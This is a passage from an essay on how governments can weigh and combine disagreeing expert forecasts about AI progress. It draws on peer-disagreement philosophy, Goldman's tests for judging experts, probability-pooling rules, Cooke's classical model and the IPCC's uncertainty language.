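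Kelly later accepted much of this in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. In one example, a mathematician finds a valid proof, but every colleague who independently checks it declares it unsound. Kelly now thinks the mathematician should become less confident, even though the proof is sound. On this "total evidence view", what people should believe depends both on the original evidence and on what others make of it. If one peer gives a hypothesis a probability of 20%, the other gives it 80%, and the evidence really supports 20%, both should end up between 20% and 50%. On the equal weight view, both should settle on 50%, whatever the evidence supports.

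Kelly describes two peers who are 70% and 90% confident in a claim when the evidence supports only 30% confidence. If they split the difference, they both arrive at 80%. It is hard to see how this could make their confidence reasonable, since both were far too confident to begin with.

One difficulty for the total evidence view is that each peer will usually think they are the one who judged the evidence correctly. Kelly answers that people have some ability to recognise good reasoning when they do it, although bad reasoning can feel just as convincing. This answer is easier to accept for a mathematical proof than for a forecast about AI research in 2029, which nobody can check line by line.

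Much of this argument matters less to someone who cannot judge the evidence. Kelly considers an outsider who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80%. For that outsider, 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer. By the same reasoning, a minister who knew nothing about the split panel except its members' answers could reasonably settle on 45%. To do better, the minister would need to learn something about the experts.

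### When the experts disagree about everything nearby

Elga thinks the equal weight view lets people keep more of their opinions than Christensen thinks it does, because political opponents seldom count each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it.

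Elga argues that if Ann set the related questions aside too, she would lose so much of her moral outlook that she would have nothing left with which to judge Beth's reliability. She could still rate Beth's mathematics or film criticism, but her moral views also bear on how far those skills predict good moral judgement. Ann therefore has no independent reason to count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view gives no definite answer about how far she should move towards Beth's view.

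Disagreements about AI often have this structure. People who think current methods will lead to general intelligence may believe that sceptics have misread a decade of steady progress, while sceptics may believe that the optimists have repeatedly mistaken high test scores for understanding. If each camp judges the other by its record on these related questions, each will conclude that the other is less reliable. That would help explain why eight weeks of discussion in 2023 hardly changed anyone's estimate of the danger from AI.

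AI experts share more of their outlook than Ann and Beth do, which limits the comparison. Most accept the same measurements, and the dates of some of their forecasts have already passed, so each camp can assess the other without assuming its own conclusions. Elga says that people who share much of their outlook and disagree about only a few connected questions should still give each other's views significant weight.

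A minister who has no settled view of the related questions also can't use Ann's reasoning. A minister who borrowed one camp's outlook to dismiss the other would be assuming that the first camp is right.

### Judging the experts instead of the question

Experts can assess one another by comparing each other's claims with what they already know. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) is about novices, who have no opinion about the subject or none that they trust. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out which witness was there and which has better eyesight.

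*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to try to settle the technical question alone, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. A minister with a week to read about scaling laws is unlikely to settle a dispute among people who have studied them for years.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two experts:

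- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

A novice often can't tell whether an expert's technical claims are true, or how strongly they would support the conclusion if they were. Goldman suggests looking instead at how the experts respond to objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. This gives the novice a reason to think the first expert's reasons are good, even though the novice doesn't share them.

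Fast, fluent answers are much weaker evidence, because practice and coaching can produce them too. A government could reduce this problem by asking each camp to reply in writing to the other's best arguments. This would probably expose an adviser who didn't know the subject. It is less likely to show which of the main camps is right, since people on both sides of the 2023 discussions came to understand each other's arguments reasonably well.

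Written replies can also help a minister who never finds out which expert is right. The minister can only trust or ignore an adviser who offers just a number, but if advisers explain what their forecasts depend on, the minister can see which assumptions matter to the decision, even when the advisers disagree.

Credentials help to exclude people who know little about AI, but they do not help a policymaker choose between the camps, which all include eminent researchers. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because institutions award them to people who have mastered methods and facts the institutions already accept. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists approve of someone's knowledge of the field, but it is much weaker evidence of an ability to predict what AI will do in ten years, for which no comparable qualification exists.

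Track records are more direct evidence of forecasting ability, but the scores so far mostly cover forecasts of only a few years.

### When numbers count

Siding with the majority seems natural. If five experts independently reach the same conclusion, and each is right 80% of the time on such questions, their agreement is very strong evidence. Each expert is four times as likely to endorse the conclusion if it is true as if it is false, so five endorsements raise even odds to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1.

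Suppose that only one of the five examined the evidence and the other four repeat whatever that person says. Those four would agree with that person whether the conclusion was true or false, so their agreement adds no evidence and the odds are only 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

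In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle about non-independent opinions that Goldman relies on as a general rule. One reason to doubt such a rule is that people who depend on others may still use some judgement, by choosing their sources well or refusing to repeat a claim that looks wrong.

Suppose the four followers each repeat the first expert's conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. If they check it independently of one another, each one who agrees multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. If all four agree, they and the first expert together give odds of about 20 to 1.

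| How the other four experts came to agree | Odds that the conclusion is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| They judged the evidence independently | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| They checked the first expert's conclusion imperfectly | About 20 to 1 | 95% |
| They repeated the first expert's conclusion | 4 to 1 | 80% |

An equal number of experts on each side doesn't mean the evidence is equal. If experts are right 80% of the time, and five independent experts reject a conclusion while another five accept it because they all trust the same source, the odds against it are 1,024 to 4, or 256 to 1. Nobody knows the real accuracy rate for forecasts of fully automated AI research, but the example shows that a government can learn more by asking how its experts reached their views than by adding more experts to the panel.

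Experts can lack independence without copying anyone. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. The students had heard the reasons for one side from teachers they knew and admired. Kelly argues that when students hold a view because their teacher holds it, their opinions add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Kelly also reports the philosopher Hartry Field's point that two people who are certain to respond to the same evidence in the same way should count as one, even if neither has influenced the other.

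Forecasters who extend the same trend in AI's time horizon are close to Field's example, as are those who based this autumn's extrapolations on the same Anthropic data. Sceptics' views can also lack independence, if they all took their view of language models from the same few critics. A government could ask panel members to record their forecasts, data and models before they meet. It could then count each camp's separate lines of reasoning, which may be far fewer than its experts.

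### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

People inside AI companies may have seen unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders can't examine, which is a good reason to give their forecasts weight. Even Kelly, who defends the steadfast view, accepts that people should defer to someone better informed, because that person's opinion is indirect evidence of what they have seen. The reason to defer is strongest while the information stays private. For example, outside experts who read METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had to trust the people who had seen the rest.

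People who work at AI companies may own shares in them or have careers that depend on them, and a forecast of fast progress can help a company attract investment and staff. Their forecasts of fast progress are therefore weaker evidence, though not worthless.

When an insider has an interest in giving one answer, that answer is less informative, but the opposite answer is still strong evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insider has a 90% chance of predicting full automation of AI research by 2029 if it is coming, and a 60% chance if it is not. A minister who starts at even odds should raise their probability only to 60% after hearing that prediction. If the insider instead predicts that automation is not coming, the minister should lower their probability to 20%, because the insider had a 10% chance of saying so if it were coming and a 40% chance if it were not.

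It can be hard to tell which answer serves someone's interest. A company might emphasise rapid progress to investors and play down dangerous capabilities to legislators. Academics may have built their careers on methods that would matter less if current ones succeeded, and groups that warn about AI may rely on donors who share their fears. A minister should therefore ask what each adviser, whether a critic of the industry or an employee, would gain from being believed on the particular question.

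Neither inside information nor financial interest seems to explain most of the disagreement. Either could lead AI company staff to forecast faster progress, but those on the LEAP panel made forecasts similar to the other experts'. These staff may not have had access to the most advanced systems, so their similar forecasts don't show that private information is unimportant. Erdil works for an AI company, yet he is more doubtful about an intelligence explosion than Kokotajlo, who does not.

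The most useful source would have an insider's access but no financial interest in the company. Independent evaluators come closest, although they usually depend on the company for access and may be unable to publish what they find. Even then, they can say how much the evidence changed their forecasts and whether they agreed on what it meant.

Governments have private information that forecasters lack. Elga imagines someone who has secretly seeded the clouds and hears a weather forecaster give a 5% chance of rain. That person shouldn't adopt the 5%, because the forecaster doesn't know about the seeding, and should ask instead what she would say if she knew. A minister planning to restrict the supply of AI chips is in the same position. The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows development much, so the minister needs to ask for a forecast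 that takes the restriction into account.

### From belief to action

Someone who cannot decide which of two experts is right can suspend judgement but may still have to act. Christensen describes two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis after studying the same patient. One gives theory A a probability of 65% and theory B 35%, and the other gives the reverse. The theories call for incompatible treatments, and the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. If the doctors regard each other as peers, both should move to about 50%. They must still choose a treatment, and they can agree on the one for B while undecided about the diagnosis, because at even odds the pain is a good reason to avoid the treatment for A.

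A minister whose experts disagree also has to consider the consequences of each choice, including leaving the present rules in place. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a serious harm that happens only if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2029. If the safeguard costs a twentieth as much as the harm would, it is worth adopting when the harm is more than 5% likely. Both camps' forecasts justify the safeguard, so the minister can act without deciding which camp to believe.

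If the safeguard costs half as much as the harm, it is worth buying only if the harm is more than 50% likely. The camp that puts the probability at 80% would buy it, and the camp that puts it at 10% would not. A minister who weighted the camps equally would arrive at 45% and narrowly reject the safeguard, but giving the 80% camp 58% of the weight would reverse the decision.

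## Combining expert probabilities into one number

The 45% that a minister gets from the split panel is a simple average. Other pooling rules, or formulas for combining probabilities, produce 40% or 31% from the same answers. Which rule to use depends partly on what the number is for. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) distinguishes a number that represents a group's members fairly from one that makes the best use of their evidence. A committee publishing a joint position may need fair representation. A minister deciding whether to pay for a safeguard wants the most accurate probability available, even if some panel members feel it neglects their views.

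### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If n experts give an event probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

With half the weight on each camp, the split panel's pooled probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, or 45%. This figure depends heavily on whom the government invites. If it had invited three members of the 80% camp for every member of the 10% camp and weighted each person equally, the pooled probability would have been 62.5%.

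Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead. This is the same as raising each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight and multiplying the results:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 4 × 1/9, which is 2/3, or a probability of 40%.

Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, squaring odds of 2/3, a probability of 40%, gives odds of 4/9, a probability of about 31%. No expert on the panel believes the probability is 45%, 40% or 31%.

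Linear and logarithmic pooling differ by only five percentage points here, but they can differ much more when some experts give probabilities close to 0 or 100%. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions, the sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. A linear pool of the two medians gives 10%, and a logarithmic pool gives 1.7%. A single answer of 0% would make the logarithmic pool 0%, whatever the other experts answered. Before using logarithmic pooling, a government should consider whether its experts can distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from a chance of one in a hundred.

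Averaging experts' dates is riskier than using either rule. Suppose one camp is 90% sure a milestone will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and the other is 90% sure it will arrive between 2051 and 2071. Averaging the ends of the two ranges gives 2039 to 2051, but neither camp gives that period more than about a 5% chance. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that ranges averaged in this way failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 professional studies. A government that wants a combined forecast of dates should pool the probabilities for each year.

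### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the panel sees evidence that is four times as likely if AI will take over AI research by the end of 2029 as if it won't. Anyone who accepts that ratio should multiply their odds by four. If the government averages the experts' probabilities and then updates the average, its probability rises from 45% to 77%. If the same experts first update on the same evidence, the 80% camp moves to 94% and the 10% camp to 31%, and their average is only 62%.

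Logarithmic pooling gives 73% in either order. If both camps have already taken the evidence into account, squaring the odds counts it twice, which brings back the problem in a worse form.

| Pooling rule | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45% | 77% | 62% |
| Logarithmic | 40% | 73% | 73% |
| Logarithmic with squared odds | 31% | 64% | 88% |

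The gap in the linear pool appears because the evidence should also change how much weight each camp gets. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of turning up if full automation was coming by 2029 and a 20% chance if not. The 80% camp would have given it a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the 10% camp 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Since the camps began with equal weights, their new weights should be proportional to these probabilities, which makes them 0.72 and 0.28. Averaging the updated forecasts of 94% and 31% with these weights gives 77%, which closes the gap.

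A government that uses averages should therefore revise the camps' weights as evidence comes in. If it leaves them equal, an AI company with a striking test result could move the official probability by 15 points just by choosing whether to publish before or after the panel reports. Dietrich and List note more generally that someone can manipulate a group's opinion this way whenever the order of pooling and updating matters.

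### What each rule preserves

Linear pooling has the compensating advantage that dividing a question into parts doesn't change the total. Suppose the government divides the split panel's question into two periods. The 80% camp gives a 40% chance of full automation by the end of 2027 and 40% in the following two years, while the 10% camp gives 1% and 9%. Linear pooling gives 20.5% and 24.5%, which still add up to 45%. Logarithmic pooling, applied to the two periods and the possibility that neither brings full automation, gives 9% and 28%, which add up to 37% instead of the 40% it gives for the undivided question. An official could therefore shift the headline figure by redesigning the questionnaire, even if no expert changed their mind.

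For questions with more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only kind of rule that both returns the experts' shared opinion whenever they all agree and bases the pooled probability of each event only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List credit this general result to work by Aczél and Wagner and by McConway in the early 1980s.

A government combining expert probabilities also has to use the same weights for every event, even if it would like to trust engineers more about chips and economists more about jobs. Otherwise, it could take a 60% probability for one outcome from one expert and a 60% probability for an incompatible outcome from another, which would total 120%.

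Combining forecasts for each event separately can also waste information. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two political scientists he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them thinks Nixon is an extraterrestrial, the man should surely ignore that professor's opinion about the address too, but a linear pool with fixed weights would still give it the same weight. An AI expert's answers to related questions may be the best evidence of how much weight their main forecast deserves.

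Another standard objection, which *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) includes in its survey, is that linear pooling can make events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. Suppose the camps also give 80% and 10% to a second milestone, and both consider the two milestones independent. The average chance of both happening is (0.64 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 32.5%, well above the 20% you get by multiplying the averaged probabilities, 0.45 × 0.45. For a minister this seems more like a strength than a fault, because the arrival of the first milestone would be a good reason to trust the 80% camp more about the second.

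Logarithmic pooling also returns any opinion that all the experts share, and it gives the same result whether updating happens before or after pooling. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that it is the only rule with this second property, given some further technical conditions. Dietrich and List don't find those conditions compelling in themselves, so the theorem is a weaker argument for logarithmic pooling than it sounds.

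No formula has both advantages, except the trivial one of adopting a single expert's opinions about everything. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the conflict and one response to it. The statistician Dennis Lindley questioned why anyone should demand both, as did Genest and Zidek (1986) in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a review of the field. A pooled probability is not any one person's belief, so it need not behave as a rational person's beliefs would. This argument is reasonable if the number only summarises a group, but it is weaker if a minister intends to adopt the number and keep updating it.

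Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. Evans and Guo (2022) disagree in *Combining Evidence*. They study how to combine several statistical analyses of the same unknown, and find linear pooling the most suitable rule because it is the only one that preserves a consensus about what the evidence favours. The disagreement matters little for the split panel, where the two rules give answers five percentage points apart. The weights matter more, since giving the camps 0.72 and 0.28 instead of equal weights raises the answer to about 60% under either rule.

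### When extremising makes sense

Experts who agree may have different evidence, and together they may know more than any of them does alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one toss come up heads, so each should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. If they saw the same toss, their combined probability should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, they have seen two heads between them, and their combined probability should be 3/4. Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling can produce 3/4, because both rules return 2/3 when every expert says 2/3.

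Squaring the odds gives 4/5, which is too high. Both tosses are evidence about the same bias, so the second head adds less than the first. The right power in this example is about 1.6. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) describes the general pattern, in which the best rule moves gradually from averaging towards something more like voting as the forecasters' information overlaps less. Forecasts from colleagues who work closely together need little or no extremising, while forecasts from people who have studied entirely separate sources may need a lot.

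*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives another reason to extremise, unrelated to private information. Someone who should say 97% can err upwards by only three points but downwards by many more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. This supports extremising a linear pool, but it gives much less support to squaring the odds of a logarithmic pool, because averaging log odds arguably avoids the problem.

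The 31% for the split panel also assumes that both camps started at 50%. Dietrich and List analyse experts who share some background knowledge and then each learn something separate. Combining two such experts' forecasts means multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds they both started with. If each camp represents one body of private evidence and both started at 50%, or odds of 1, the combined odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which gives the same 31%. If both started at 20%, or odds of 1/4, the combined odds are 4/9 ÷ 1/4 = 16/9, or 64%. In that case, extremising moves the forecast up, away from 20% and past 50%.

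The number of separate bodies of evidence matters just as much. If the panel had 20 members who had all started at 50% and each learned something nobody else knew, multiplying their odds would give 0.03%. That is far too low for experts who have mostly read the same papers and looked at the same trends.

Extremising has worked well on geopolitical forecasts, but *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online forum post, warns that it leaves the analyst free to choose the power. A power that suited past questions may not suit new ones. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers making a pooled forecast less extreme instead. In the split panel, the camps disagree mainly about how to interpret shared evidence and probably never had a common starting point, so 31% is the hardest of the three figures to defend.

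### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Since the weights matter so much, it would help to base them on more than an official's impression of the experts. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in 1988. It tests experts during expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from them one by one. Colson and Cooke describe how it works.

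The analysts write two sets of questions. The first asks for the quantities the government wants to know. The second contains test questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts will be able to find out. For each question, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range, usually one that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

The analysts then calculate a calibration score, which Colson and Cooke prefer to call statistical accuracy. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and three true values fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 7% of the time, so bad luck is a plausible explanation. The chance of seven or more falling outside is about one in 110,000, which makes bad luck implausible. The full test also checks how often the true values fall above and below the expert's middle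 estimate.

An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the analysts also calculate an information score, which rewards narrow ones. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, but give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, chosen to give the combined forecast its best score on the test questions. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1 and use them in a linear pool.

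In a hypothetical panel, an expert with an accuracy score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 gets the same weight as one with scores of 0.25 and 2. A third expert gives narrower ranges and has an information score of 3, but an accuracy score of only 0.001, and so gets less than 1% of the total weight even without a cut-off. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while information scores differ much less, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

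Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. This is a good reason to doubt the ranges given by any untested expert.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tested whether performance weights improve the combined forecast. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies on the questions used to set them, but that is an easy test. Cross-validation is a harder test, in which analysts set the weights with some of the test questions and score the forecast on the rest. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would happen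 about once in a thousand times.

In cross-validation, the performance-weighted forecasts were only about three-quarters as statistically accurate as the equally weighted ones, but about twice as informative. Their combined score was higher because their ranges were narrower. Given these results, a government that mainly fears being surprised could reasonably prefer equal weights. In one of the studies, equal weights did better no matter how the analysts divided the questions.

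Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights would work on new questions and whether the scoring encouraged experts to answer each question honestly. Colson and Cooke can guarantee only that the scoring encourages honesty in the long run, across an expert's answers as a set. Cooke (2008) considered performance on new questions the most important issue Clemen raised. In Clemen's preliminary test, performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, extended the test to 40 studies and found no significant advantage over equal weights.

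Both tests removed one question at a time, and Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the results against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, both experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses give the 80% expert four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast for the removed toss then gives tails only a 32% chance. Performance weighting scores badly because each removal shifts weight towards the expert who gave the removed result a lower probability.

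This is a convincing criticism of that test, though it doesn't prove that performance weights are better. Cooke invented the method and has an interest in defending it. However, Colson and Cooke also discuss a separate group's larger analysis, mostly of earlier studies, which found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62. In economics, performance weights estimated from past forecasts often do no better than a simple average. Overall, testing experts usually seems to help if the test questions resemble the ones that matter.

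### Whether AI has good enough test questions

New figures for AI test scores, company revenues, computing power and the length of tasks that AI can complete come out every few months, so a government could easily put together the seven to 17 test questions that the 33 studies used. It would be much harder to find questions that would show which experts are right about full automation of AI research.

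One problem with the calculation of one chance in 110,000 is that it treats the ten answers as independent trials, although the questions overlap. A single oversight, such as failing to foresee reasoning models, can make several answers wrong. Ten such questions may contain only two or three independent tests, so the calibration score would count one mistake or one lucky guess several times.

Another problem is that people who forecast well on one subject may not forecast well on another. Colson and Cooke cite the success of superforecasters as support for choosing people by performance. A forecasting tournament selected roughly the best 2% of its participants by their record on current events, in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero. But superforecasters later underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did. Similarly, a good record on questions about test scores in 2027 may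 not show who can forecast a runaway feedback loop in AI research.

*Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (Morgan, 2014) raises the more basic possibility that nobody has the relevant forecasting skill. Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. Predictive skill is more doubtful when outcomes depend on how people and societies behave than when they depend on well-tested scientific models. Full automation of AI research depends on such behavior, since companies must decide to attempt it and governments could stop them.

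The most useful test questions would be about AI research itself, on points where the camps now disagree. Examples might include how fast a company's models will be improving in a year, as measured by an outside evaluator, or how much progress will slow if the supply of computing power stops growing. Even a handful of good questions would help identify forecasters whose ranges are far too narrow, but it couldn't justify a precise division of weight between two camps that both pass.

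### Whether to combine the forecasts at all

Some specialists in expert elicitation would rather not produce a single number. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that the share of experts who hold a view doesn't measure the probability that it is correct. When experts disagree because they hold different models of how the world works, an analyst should work out what each model implies for the decision. An average is unnecessary if every model leads to the same choice, and if they lead to different choices, it hides a disagreement the policymaker needs to know about.

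Morgan, who like Keith has elicited probabilities from climate scientists, generally prefers to show the range of judgements. If the experts have very different models, a combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks. In the split panel, for example, one camp expects a feedback loop that would make full automation likely, and the other expects bottlenecks that would prevent it. The 45% average doesn't describe any mechanism, so a minister can't ask what would make it rise or fall.

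Morgan also warns against feeding combined judgements into a model whose output isn't proportional to its input. Suppose one camp expects AI research to run at twice its normal pace and the other expects ten times, and the number of inspectors a regulator needs grows with the square of the pace. The two forecasts imply 4 and 100 times as many inspectors, an average of 52. Averaging the pace first gives six times, which implies only 36. Pooling full probability distributions would avoid this mistake. But if analysts pooled several inputs separately, they could still pair one camp's pace of research with the other camp's supply of chips, a combination neither camp expects.

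In the classic reply, *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* argues that a decision should use all available information and so needs a single distribution. A minister who refuses to choose weights must still choose a policy, which will usually favour one camp. Suppose a safeguard against the harm from fully automated AI research by the end of 2029 costs a fraction c of that harm. On average, it is worth buying if the weight on the 80% camp exceeds (c − 0.1) ÷ 0.7.

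If the safeguard costs a fifth as much as the harm, it is worth buying once the weight on the 80% camp exceeds 14%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is therefore implicitly treating that camp as very probably wrong. If the same minister then buys a second safeguard, which would prevent an equally serious harm under the same conditions but costs 60% as much as that harm, the purchase makes sense only if the 80% camp deserves more than 71% of the weight. No set of weights supports both decisions, and choosing the weights openly would have made that clear.

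This reply doesn't show that the panel itself should publish an average, because the experts can report each camp's forecast and reasons separately, as Keith and Morgan would like, and the minister can apply weights when a decision requires them. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly suggests that analysts may do best to keep divergent judgements separate and see how each affects the result. The minister could then ask how much the weights would have to change to alter the decision, which is easier to answer than what the weights should be.

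The argument about implicit weights also assumes that the minister wants the lowest cost on average. Someone who chooses a policy because its worst outcome is tolerable may reject that aim, and needn't be assigning the camps any weights.

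## How climate assessments report likelihood and disagreement

A panel that doesn't publish an average needs another way to tell a government what its members think. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, has the longest experience of doing this on a large scale. Its authors review published research instead of carrying out their own. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. Government representatives approve the summary of each group's report line by line, so its statements about uncertainty have to satisfy both them and the scientists.

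### From loose words to fixed ones

In ordinary speech, "likely" can mean anything from slightly better than even to almost certain. In 2000 Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote guidance for the IPCC's Third Assessment Report that introduced calibrated language, meaning fixed words tied to stated probability ranges or levels of confidence. They reasoned that if scientists attached no probabilities to their findings, readers who knew less would supply their own. On their scale, "high confidence" meant a 67 to 95% chance that a finding was correct. Authors who couldn't give a number could choose from four labels based on the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. The label for plenty of evidence and little agreement was "competing explanations".

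The working groups applied the guidance differently. The physical scientists devised their own scale for the likelihood of outcomes, while the group that studied the effects of climate change used the confidence scale. The IPCC (2005) guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report kept both scales, with numbers attached to each, and included a third for evidence and agreement. In the 2007 report, each working group relied mainly on a different scale.

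The report also contained errors, which led the United Nations and the IPCC to ask for an outside review. The best known error was a statement that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The next sentence in the draft predicted that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. One reviewer pointed out the contradiction, but the authors left it in.

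*Climate Change Assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, found that authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence behind them. One such claim was that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by "up to 50%" by 2020. High confidence was supposed to mean about an eight in ten chance of being correct, but the claim rested on a small number of unpublished studies. The words "up to" also made it almost impossible to refute, since even a 1% fall would be consistent with it.

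Many of the 71 conclusions about future effects in the same summary included no date and no assumption about how much the climate would change. The InterAcademy Council objected to assigning probabilities to such statements. A vague enough statement will probably turn out true under some circumstances, so a government learns almost nothing from very high confidence in it.

The review also questioned why the physical scientists needed two scales. Someone could have very high confidence that two fair dice are extremely unlikely to produce two sixes, but it is simpler to call two sixes extremely unlikely. The criticism is fair when everyone knows how the probability arises, as with dice, but it is weaker for the bent coin that nobody has tossed.

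### The current rules

The IPCC rewrote its guidance in the same year and has used the new version in every major report since. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines seven likelihood terms.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
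| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" for 95 to 100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50%, and "extremely unlikely" for 0 to 5%. The ranges overlap. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so a reader who sees "likely" can't assume the probability is below 90%. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Under the guidance, authors should prefer a precise range or a full probability distribution to any of these words when they can give one.

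Authors judge their confidence in a finding by first rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Together, the ratings suggest a confidence level from very low to very high, but authors have some freedom in choosing it. They can normally express high or very high confidence when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way and experts agree about them. The chapter must include a "traceable account" of how its authors reached their judgement, so that others can check it.

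The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) explains that the older guidance gave confidence levels a numerical meaning and the new guidance removed it. This change should stop readers from treating "medium confidence" as a 50% chance.

If authors don't understand a process well, or can't tell whether a quantity will rise or fall, they should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. If they know the direction or rough size of a change, they should state their confidence where they can. They should give a likelihood for an event, or a full probability distribution, only if their confidence in it is high or very high.

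Under these rules, one camp's 80% on the split panel is "likely" and the other camp's 10% is on the boundary of "very unlikely". Their linear average of 45% and their logarithmic average of 40% are both "about as likely as not", but the 31% that comes from squaring the odds is "unlikely". The choice of formula would therefore change the official term. Mastrandrea and colleagues would not let the panel use any of these terms, because authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, and a panel this divided could hardly claim high confidence in any probability.

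If the panel judged the evidence to be limited, it would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain why. If it judged the evidence to be medium, it would have to choose a scale itself, because the instructions for choosing between the scales cover only six of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. Either way, the minister would learn that the experts disagree, but might not learn that half of them consider the event likely. The old label "competing explanations" would at least have suggested rival views to ask about.

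The guidance offers some protection against this. It tells authors to decide early where they should describe a range of views and where they should aim for a collective one. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own judgements before any discussion. Two of the IPCC's hardest cases show how much it matters whether authors follow such advice.

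### Climate sensitivity

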